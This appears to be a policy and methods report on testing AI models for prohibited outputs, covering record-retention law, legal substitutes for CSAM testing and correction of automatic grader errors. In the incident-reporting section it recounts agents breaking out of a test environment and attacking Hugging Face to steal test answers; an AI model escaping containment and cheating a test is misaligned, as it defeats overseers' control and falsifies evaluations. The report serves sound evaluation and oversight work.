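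California considered a similar requirement in an earlier draft of SB 53, which would have made large developers commission annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed it, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). In September 2026 the state instead enacted two laws on auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so an auditor could carry one out without re-grading any outputs.

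*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, has a similar emphasis. Under the bill, licensed organisations would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and risk mitigation are adequate.

### Incident reports and missing evidence

State laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, makes this criticism of all three states, and the Illinois text supports it. A developer there has 72 hours to report the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but the reporting rules do not require the developer to save the logs.

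Harmful outputs in a test seldom count as incidents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. Under these rules, a laboratory does not have to report that a model gave weapons instructions when a test asked for them.

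Outsiders may still want the evidence when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arnold and Llerena list what the public still did not know, including how secure the test environment was, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and how their safeguards differed from those of released models. A good run record would contain this information. To learn whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, an investigator would need the test's output, which in this kind of test is the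 record of those actions.

Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. Michael Celone and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), argue that analyzing an incident's root cause gives plaintiffs evidence of fault and defective design, so firms document less than safety engineering needs. A duty to preserve evidence would take away that choice after an incident, but applying it to all test results might lead a company to run fewer tests. Arnold and Llerena see a related problem with reporting duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it badly.

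Federal action has so far also focused on disclosure. In October 2026 a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the thinking behind this kind of law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. LaRoche's criticism applies to this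 plan because more capable assessors are of limited use if a developer has lawfully deleted the records they would assess.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

European rules require more detailed test records and longer retention. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation that covers testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also conduct and document adversarial testing. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market.

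A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model's release, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. Most leading American developers signed, though Meta declined. A run record with a written account of the method would satisfy these commitments.

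Under the code, a signatory's report to the AI Office on each model must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can interpret the results for itself. The signatory must send any other output that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The Office can later ask for more samples.

Five random samples provide very little information about a low violation rate. In the invented example, the chance that five outputs drawn from the 10,000 include at least one of the 200 flagged outputs is 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%. The Office would usually receive five refusals or harmless answers. Its right to ask for more therefore matters most, and a signatory that deleted its outputs after sending the first five could not meet such a request.

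The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The samples should therefore rarely include CSAM. Some may still be hard to send, since American export rules can restrict what a developer shows to officials in Brussels.

Europe's incident rules share some of the American weaknesses. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* contrasts this with doubts about whether the American state laws covered the attack. But GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. After an incident, the AI Office depends largely on the evidence the company has kept.

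### Reported CSAM and the one-year rule

American law requires some companies to store child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An online service that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline, a national reporting centre run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit. Since 2024, the REPORT Act has required the service to preserve the contents of its report for one year.

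The previous period was 90 days, which was often too short for police. The CyberTipline received more than 36 million reports in 2023, and investigators could take months to reach a case. By then, the service might have deleted the evidence. The Act also lets a service keep the material longer to combat child exploitation online, and requires it to follow a federal cybersecurity framework when storing the material.

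Lawmakers wrote this rule for material that a service finds among its users' files and messages, so it is unclear whether the rule covers images that a developer's own staff generate in a test. It applies to providers of electronic communication services and of computing services offered to the public. That probably includes a company with a hosted chatbot, but not a university group that tests a downloaded model on its own machines.

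If a company does count as a provider, it is unclear whether it must report images from its own tests. A provider must report when it has actual knowledge of facts that indicate an apparent violation of certain statutes, including section 2252A, and this duty is not expressly limited to what customers do. Read literally, it could cover a photorealistic abuse image from an internal test. The company would then be reporting its own employees for making the image. The law protects a provider from most claims over reporting and preserving material, but not from claims over producing it. Drawings and cartoons that are illegal only under section 1466A would not trigger the duty, because the reporting statute does not list that section.

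A company that gets such an output by accident needs legal advice before it deletes anything, since deleting the output might breach one statute and storing it might breach another. A preserved copy would be no use to a safety auditor, because the provider must hold it securely, limit employees' access to what compliance requires, and keep it to support a criminal investigation.

### Lawsuits and retention orders

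A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit in an American court must stop deleting relevant evidence, even if it normally deletes records on a schedule. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. If a company loses electronic evidence it should have preserved, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side. If the company destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

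In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments. The obligation to keep saving new outputs ended that September. The case concerned users' conversations, but a court could make a similar order about test outputs if they were relevant to a claim that a company knew its model was dangerous.

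Regulators can do the same. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social network X to retain all internal documents and data about Grok, its built-in chatbot, until the end of 2026. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission issue such orders to very large platforms to check whether they comply with the Act.

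An order to retain all internal data about a chatbot would include the outputs of safety tests on it. Some of those outputs might be illegal to possess, and the order would not clearly make it legal to keep them. The company would then have to ask the regulator or the police to take custody of the material.

Legal holds and retention orders apply only to what still exists when the duty to preserve records begins. A laboratory whose written policy, adopted before any dispute, is to delete outputs within days is in a much stronger position than one that starts deleting after a complaint arrives. The policy should name someone with the power to suspend it.

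### Data-protection law sets a limit

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose for using the data requires. An output counts as personal data if it relates to an identifiable living person, even if it is false. This includes a model's guess at someone's home address and a fake naked image of a real person. It doesn't include an image of someone who doesn't exist or, normally, instructions for making a weapon.

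The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the laboratory has to choose one and be able to justify it. The chance that an auditor might one day want a fake intimate image is a weak justification for keeping it indefinitely. An audit planned within six months is a better justification. The laboratory may keep data for longer if it does so solely for scientific research and has safeguards, such as replacing names with codes.

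A legal duty to keep data can also justify storage under the GDPR, but only if the duty comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so California's five-year rule does not qualify. A developer subject to both laws would have to show a legitimate interest in keeping the data that outweighs the effect on the person concerned. It can avoid the conflict by leaving personal data out of the documents it publishes in California, since it would then have nothing to redact.

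Run records may also contain personal data, such as the names of the people who graded the outputs or mentions of real people in prompts. Replacing graders' names with codes would let an auditor check whether one grader was unusually strict without learning who it was.

### Which duties need the outputs

| Duty | What to keep | How long | Is a run record enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: redactions | Whatever the developer removed from a published document | Five years | Yes, unless the document quoted an output |
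| SB 315: audits | The unredacted audit report | While the model is deployed, plus five years | The report is a separate document; the auditor may ask for any outputs that still exist |
| EU AI Act and code: test documentation | Methods and results | 10 years after release | Yes, with a written account of the method |
| EU code: samples | At least five random inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation, and more on request | No separate period for the unsent outputs | No |
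| EU code: serious incidents | Information gathered about the incident | At least five years | Often not, if the model's actions were the incident |
| REPORT Act | The contents of a CSAM report | One year | No, where the Act applies |
| Litigation hold or retention order | Relevant evidence | Until the case or order ends | No, if the outputs are relevant |

Only the EU code calls for outputs as a routine part of testing, and it mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and other subjects where the material is often lawful to possess. For CSAM, the duties that might require storage arise from a report, a lawsuit or an order. A laboratory can therefore usually plan to keep the run record for 10 years and delete the outputs much sooner, as long as it can stop the deletion when one of those events occurs.

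## Decide whether the harmful output must be generated at all

If a test never produces a prohibited output, the laboratory has nothing dangerous to store and can show an auditor everything it has. But the test then measures something other than a violation rate, such as what was in the model's training data, whether the model can do a similar but harmless task, or whether it starts to comply with a request. The laboratory still has to explain how that result bears on the danger it cares about.

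When testing for weapons instructions or malware, a laboratory can often choose between generating the harmful output and using a substitute, but it usually has no such choice with CSAM because generating the images is illegal. AISI says that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

### Reading the model instead of its outputs

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Many people customise these models with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adaptor, a small file of changes to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. To change a weight matrix W, the file stores two thin matrices, B and A, instead of a full replacement, and the software adds their product to the original to get W′ = W + BA. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma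 and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a typical adaptor for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as about 25 megabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the whole model.

Offenders train and trade adaptors that specialise a model in CSAM, sometimes of a particular child. A platform that hosts adaptors wants to catch these before anyone downloads them, but it can't lawfully test each one by generating images. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes Gaussian probing, which examines the model's internal activity without producing an image.

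The tester loads the adaptor into its base model and feeds in arrays of random noise, called probes, without any prompt. The model carries out its denoising steps, 30 of them in the experiments. At each step the tester records the activations, meaning the numbers that one chosen layer of the network computes. Averaging these over the steps and then over the probes gives a single list of numbers for each adaptor:

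Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adaptor, νⱼ is the j-th of m probes, T is the number of steps, and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the set of activations at step t. The tester then trains a linear classifier on the lists from adaptors whose content is known, and uses it to label new adaptors. For the larger base models, the researchers combined the results from several layers.

A small change to the weights shifts the activations by roughly the size of the change times the model's sensitivity to it, so changes that hardly affect the computation also hardly affect the list. In principle, two adaptors that do the same thing should produce similar lists even if their weights are quite different.

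Suriyakumar and colleagues first tried the method on legal pornography. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult sexual images, randomized the training settings so the classifier could not use them as a shortcut, and ran 1,024 probes on each adaptor. They used three base models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev), which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. The classifier was almost perfect when it had seen other adaptors from the same image collections, and less accurate, though still good, on collections it had never seen.

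A rival classifier that used the raw weights did better on unseen collections for two of the three base models. But it could also distinguish one harmless collection from another, which suggests that it was partly recognising the collection rather than the sexual content. The researchers then tested both classifiers on about 1,000 SDXL adaptors from CivitAI, a public hosting site. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen adult adaptor above a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gaussian probing scored 0.924 and the raw-weight classifier 0.920. When the researchers rescaled the weights, as an uploader might do to disguise an adaptor, the raw-weight classifier fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing scored 0.943. The labels in this test were imperfect, since they came from the uploaders' descriptions,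 user reports and an automatic check of sample pictures.

For CSAM the researchers had far fewer adaptors:

| Base model | CSAM adaptors | Probes per adaptor | Correctly identified | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | All | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 512 | All | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | All | 4% |

The last column shows how high the miss rate could plausibly be despite a perfect score on a small sample. A method that misses a share p of such adaptors will still find all n in a sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the column gives the p at which that probability falls to 5%. This assumes that the sample resembles what offenders will upload in future. Zewe reports the result as 100% accuracy in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, but that figure covers only these 126 adaptors and doesn't count false alarms.

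The classifier wrongly labelled 4.21% of the harmless FLUX adaptors as CSAM, and under 1% of those for the other two base models. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors, some of which may have had CSAM in their training data. On a platform that receives 100,000 harmless adaptors a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 wrong flags a month, and staff could not check any of them by generating an image. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the groups are separable, and do not claim near-perfect detection in real use.

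The researchers never possessed the CSAM adaptors. Authorised entities kept them throughout, and the team ran its tests through those entities. The team withholds the adaptors' location, how it got access to them and how they were verified, to avoid helping anyone find them.

### What Gaussian probing cannot detect

Gaussian probing detects whether someone fine-tuned an adaptor directly on a given kind of material. A model can also get the same ability from a combination of two adaptors that are harmless separately, from a merge of several models, or from its base model. Zewe reports that the team has not yet tested base models. The method also doesn't measure a violation rate, and it requires the weights, so an outsider can't use it on a commercial model without the company's help.

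The method also has legal limits. The team chose not to search for the most revealing probes, because the search might find inputs that generate CSAM and could look like intent to generate it. A laboratory using the method should avoid saving the partly denoised pictures along with the activations, since US law may count them as images.

The earlier method of Yuan and colleagues compares how a customised model and its base version process a few reference images of whatever the tester is checking for. It was over 90% accurate on 320 models that the researchers had trained and 690 from CivitAI. Using it to check for CSAM would require the tester to possess the reference images, which is a crime. But it was tested mostly on celebrities and fictional characters, and a platform could lawfully use it to find adaptors that reproduce a real adult's face, a first step towards fake intimate images.

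A small experiment on language-model adaptors shows how badly a classifier can fail on an unfamiliar training method. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adaptors for a small Llama model. A classifier that read their weights made no errors in separating healthy adaptors from those trained to prefer worse answers. Paul then tried it on adaptors made by a different technique, which writes a calculated change straight into the weights. The classifier rated every one of these as healthier than every harmful adaptor of the familiar kind. A platform would have to learn of each new technique and then retrain the classifier for it.

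### Testing a harmless combination

A tester who has no adaptor to examine can check whether a model has the separate abilities that a prohibited output would require. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) suggests testing whether an image model can produce adult sexual content and, separately, whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. Neither test requires an illegal image. Thorn argues that if the model does both readily and is good at combining things it learned separately, it may well be able to produce CSAM.

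Mithani reports a simpler version of this argument, in which the first two abilities are enough. But the third condition matters because models differ in how well they combine ideas. Thorn calls this an open area of research, and Kale and colleagues list how to block such combinations among the unsolved problems of child safety. The natural way to test the third condition is with a harmless combination.

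In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could prevent AI-generated CSAM by removing all pictures of children from the training data. They used pictures of a child wearing glasses instead of CSAM. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see the person as a child.

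The researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in a collection of captioned images. The best found 94% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without. They then trained image models from scratch on two public collections, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, using each collection once in full and once after filtering. They estimated that the filter left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger. Human raters judged whether each output showed a child wearing glasses, and the researchers counted an output as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it did.

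If a share r of outputs succeed, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Creţu and colleagues report the smallest n that brings this chance to 95%. With handwritten prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts for the smaller collection and nine for the larger. With prompts refined by a program, they needed nine and seven, respectively. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24%, so the model still succeeded more than one time in five after the filter had removed about 94% of the children. After fine-tuning on pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

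A better filter would not solve the problem for models that anyone can download and modify. One experiment imitated a perfect filter by testing a version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Prompts alone never produced the character. After the model was fine-tuned on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 outputs showed it wearing glasses.

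### What a stand-in proves about the real case

The study gives good evidence that filtering is a weak defence. Filtering is supposed to leave the model without one half of the combination, but the models produced the combination anyway. Showing that a defence works would be much harder with the same method. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. For example, their test covered only pictures with faces. They could not check how well the stand-in matched the real case, because that would have meant generating CSAM.

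A stand-in can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. A commercial image generator may have a filter that blocks sexual images of children but not images of glasses. The harmless test would then measure what the underlying model can do, but not whether the filter works. A yes-or-no score can also hide a defence's effect. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be roughly six to eight years older than those in the unfiltered models', but both sets of pictures counted as successes.

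Testers also use stand-ins for biological weapons, and two studies from early 2026 show how much the choice of stand-in can affect the results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners took written biology tests, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, beginners instead did laboratory work, including growing cells, copying DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with a language model completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

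Language models appear to help beginners a great deal in the written tests but not at all in the laboratory trial. The trial is closer to the real danger, but so few people succeeded that its result is compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the success rate to more than a doubling. It also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Reports of either kind of result should name the task in the headline claim instead of using a general phrase such as "biological weapons capability".

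For CSAM, the United Kingdom's authorised testers could provide the missing comparison by running a harmless stand-in and the real test on the same models, then publishing only the two sets of success rates. If the rates rose and fell together across many models, testers elsewhere would have a reason to trust the stand-in.

### Stopping before the output is complete

A tester can cut off each of a language model's answers after a sentence or two and grade only whether the model refused. The tester can also ask for an outline or description instead of the full content. In both cases, the archive will usually lack the details that make an output dangerous.

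A refusal count shows whether the model's safeguards responded to the request, but not what the model would have gone on to write. Some answers open with "certainly" and continue with something useless, while others open with a warning and then give the instructions.

Suppose the laboratory in the invented example cuts off all 10,000 answers after 50 words, and 300 of the openings look compliant. If the model had finished every answer, 180 of those 300 would have become prohibited outputs, and so would 20 answers that began like refusals. The shortened test gives a rate of 3%, when the true rate is 2%. With other numbers it could underestimate the true rate, so the shortened rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on it.

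Short answers are also a poor guide to severity, because the first 50 words seldom show how complete the rest will be. An automatic grader can misclassify nonsense as compliance. Some of Paul's adaptors damaged the language model so badly that it only repeated fragments of text, and a safety classifier labelled this output "unsafe", which inflated the measured rate of harmful compliance. Checking that an answer makes sense is harder when the laboratory has kept only its opening.

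A laboratory can estimate these errors by running both versions of the test on a subject where full answers are lawful and fairly safe, then comparing the rates. A correction based on that comparison may not hold exactly for other subjects, because developers train models to refuse some subjects more firmly than others.

None of this makes it safe to test an image model for CSAM. Submitting the prompt can itself be a criminal attempt in the United States, and Thorn advises developers to consult lawyers before trying to generate such material. Stopping the model halfway through a picture may not help. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt has the most influence in the early steps, so a half-finished file may already determine much of the picture, and anyone with the model could complete it. A written description avoids the American image statutes, but it doesn't show whether the image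 model could draw the scene.

### Choosing a test and keeping the evidence

The laboratory should decide what it wants to claim before deciding what to generate. It needs full outputs only if the claim depends on their content, as with a violation rate or a finding that a model gives complete instructions for a weapon. To claim that the safeguards refuse most requests, it can use shortened answers if sending the prompts is lawful. To show that a defence fails to stop a model combining two ideas, it can test a harmless combination. To screen an uploaded adaptor, it can use Gaussian probing if an authorised body can supply known examples to train the classifier.

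If only the full output would support a claim and producing that output is illegal, the laboratory has to find an authorised tester or publish a narrower claim. For instance, if a model fails to draw a child wearing glasses, the laboratory should report that result and not claim that the model cannot produce CSAM.

Substitute tests can leave an auditor much better evidence. The pictures in a harmless-combination test are legal to hold, so a second grader can check all of them, including those the first grader counted as failures. Creţu and colleagues have also published their code, but they could not share the models customised to depict three real child actors, which they used in part of their study. They committed to deleting those models on publication because others could misuse them.

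With Gaussian probing, the laboratory can keep the averaged activations, the labels, the classifier and the random seed that produced the noise. An auditor can then recompute every score without seeing any images. Anyone with lawful access to the adaptors can also repeat the probing with fresh noise, because Suriyakumar and colleagues found that averages from different sets of probes were indistinguishable.

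The labels are harder to check because only someone with access to the CSAM adaptors could confirm that the authorised entities labelled them correctly. The team planned to delete its pornographic images and the adaptors trained on them after publication, so nobody could repeat the first experiment on the same files. A laboratory that uses the method for screening should give its classifier to auditors privately, because an offender with a copy could keep altering an adaptor until it passed.

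## Score each output before deleting it

A laboratory that needs full outputs to support its claim can avoid archiving them by grading each output as soon as the model returns it, recording the label and deleting the output. The label is then the only evidence of what the model produced, so the laboratory has to measure the grader's mistakes while the outputs still exist.

### How to grade and delete

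A program sends one prompt to the model and holds the output in memory without saving it to disk. An automatic grader on the same machine reads the output and returns a label, usually with a score. The program adds the label and any score to the run record, discards the output and sends the next prompt.

Ordinary software can leave copies of an output behind. Operating systems move data from memory to disk when memory runs short, and crash reports and debugging logs may contain whatever the program was processing. The laboratory has to turn these features off before the run. It should also avoid graders hosted by other companies, since using one puts a copy on someone else's servers and may interrupt the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that submitting harmful material for grading often led to account suspensions.

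Some outputs can't be deleted automatically. The Technology Coalition believes companies must report illegal child abuse content from red teaming to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or another relevant authority, and the one-year preservation rule may then apply. If the grader flags apparent CSAM, the program should stop and alert a named person. The Coalition has written a standard template for these reports so that police know the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. Grading in memory does not make it lawful to generate such an image.

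If people also grade some of the outputs, the laboratory has to keep those outputs for hours or days. It can encrypt them and delete them on a fixed date.

### What the run record must contain

A label is of little use unless the reader knows exactly what produced it, including both the grader's model and its instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic graders on the same outputs. Four of the graders used GPT-4o, each with a different set of instructions from published papers. One of the researchers had labelled 1,040 of the outputs by hand and judged 48 of them harmful. Depending on its instructions, GPT-4o missed between 7 and 16 of those 48 and wrongly flagged between 8 and 24 others.

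| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, which safeguards were on, and whether it matches the released version |
| Prompt | Full text or an identifier, and the number of attempts |
| Sampling settings | How random the model's choices were, the random seed if there was one, and the maximum length |
| Grader | Version, full instructions, cutoff between "prohibited" and "not prohibited", and how much of the output it read |
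| Result | Label, raw score or confidence, and whether a filter blocked the request |
| Time | When the model answered and when the grader ran |

Even small details in these entries can change the result. One classifier in the comparison read only the first 1,500 characters of each output, so it would have missed anything harmful after that point. The number of attempts matters because some attacks try many variations of a prompt and count as successful if the grader flags any output. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 harmless outputs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

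Keeping the raw scores lets readers change the cutoff after the outputs are deleted. One version of GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5. The same ratings gave a violation rate of 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as violations, and 1.3% when only 5s counted, as in some papers.

Most other mistakes can't be corrected once the output is deleted. In one case, a model that was asked to write fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two graders flagged it as violent, and two others treated it as parody. If the record contains only the label "prohibited", nobody can later check whether the output was a joke or rescore it under a better definition.

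### When the prompt is also hazardous

A prompt can be dangerous too. It may contain a working method of getting past a model's safeguards, or name a pathogen and the change that would make it more harmful. A prompt for an image editor may include a photograph of a real child. The laboratory can keep such prompts in a separate file with restricted access and refer to each one by an identifier in the run record. If the prompts come from a published benchmark, the benchmark's name, version and item numbers are enough to identify them.

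McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of how to publish a dangerous question. The published version includes an identifier, what the answer must contain, and how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test, but blacks out the pathogen and the trait to be modified. A reader can judge what kind of task the model faced without learning how to do it. The full text can go to an independent body. Several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

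### How often automatic graders are wrong

As in the invented example, prohibited outputs were rare in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. They used 520 prompts from a public benchmark, and the hand-labelled outputs came from one type of attack on two Llama models. The table compares each grader with the human labels. Its last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

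| Grader | Harmful outputs missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, without criteria | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, without criteria | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
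| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

Some of these are plain errors. OpenAI's moderation tool reads the output without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Others result from how harm was defined. The person who labelled the outputs counted any real steps towards a weapon as harmful, even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do damage. Another person might have used different criteria, and Wan and colleagues do not treat these labels as the truth.

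Graders can also mistake safety advice for harm. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checked its automatic grader against human judgments of 500 outputs. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. At that rate, nearly 14%, the grader would flag well over 1,000 of every 10,000 safe outputs.

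People also find some outputs hard to label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters read 240 outputs and settled their disagreements. Only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful, and GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 103 of those. The researchers deliberately included many outputs on which automatic graders disagreed, so outputs from an ordinary run would be easier to label. Still, a run record should allow the label "ambiguous", and the laboratory can publish the violation rate twice, once counting those outputs as safe and once as harmful.

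A grader's errors can reverse a conclusion. The HarmBench classifier put the violation rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, making Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making it look more dangerous. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar reversal for attack methods. In one comparison, a method that tries many variations of each prompt seemed the most successful but fell to last place after the researchers accounted for false alarms.

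### Correcting the violation rate

A laboratory that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two quantities. Sensitivity, s, is the share of truly prohibited outputs that the grader flags. Specificity, c, is the share of other outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true violation rate, the share of outputs that the grader flags, q, consists of the prohibited outputs it catches plus its false alarms:

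q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the invented example, the grader flagged 200 of 10,000 outputs, so q is 0.02. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 99%. The true rate is then 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%, and roughly half of the flags are false:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly prohibited | 101 | 11 | 112 |
| Not prohibited | 99 | 9,789 | 9,888 |
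| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A grader that correctly clears 99% of harmless outputs still does badly here because there are so many of them. It wrongly flags about 99 of the 9,888 harmless outputs, which is almost as many as the harmful outputs it correctly catches.

The estimated true rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. It would be 1.7% if the specificity were 99.5%, and 0.6% if it were 98.5%. Llama Guard 3 had one of the best scores in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, but it flagged 2% of the harmless outputs. A grader with that false-alarm rate could account for the laboratory's entire 2% even if the model never returned anything prohibited. Sensitivity matters much less in this example, since raising it from 80% to 100% lowers the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.0%.

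The laboratory therefore needs a precise estimate of the specificity. If people check 500 harmless outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged 1% of them, the true violation rate could be from about 0.1% to 2.1%, using the usual margin of error. With 5,000 harmless outputs, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.4%. Both ranges would be somewhat wider if they included the uncertainty in the sensitivity and in the run itself.

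*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to say whether a published rate is corrected, give the grader's error rates with confidence intervals, and state how many outputs they used to measure those error rates. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. The formula divides by s + c − 1, which approaches zero as the grader gets closer to guessing, so small measurement errors become large errors in the corrected rate.

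### Why borrowed error rates fail

A grader's error rates change with the outputs it scores, so a laboratory cannot safely take them from a published study and delete its own outputs at once. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful outputs in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, and the figures there imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. When Wan and colleagues used it, it caught only 56% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the harmless ones. The two studies used different outputs and different people to label them. Correcting one test with the other's error rates would give a meaningless answer.

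Error rates can differ even between two models in the same test. The classifier missed 5 of 22 harmful outputs from Llama 2 but 16 of 26 from Llama 3, mostly because it overlooked fake news and fake reviews. Correcting both models' results with the classifier's average error rates would give violation rates of 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. This would widen the gap between them from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, although the human labels put them less than one point apart. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* says that evaluators who use one set of error rates for several models must justify doing so.

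The laboratory should therefore measure grading errors separately for each model, using outputs from the run it is reporting, and finish before the deletion date. After the outputs are deleted, it could measure the errors only by running the models again and grading new outputs, which would create more prohibited material.

### What to do before the deletion date

The laboratory should use two graders that are independent of each other and of the model under test. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automatic graders give higher marks to models from their own family. The laboratory should record both graders' labels for every output and publish a measure of their agreement.

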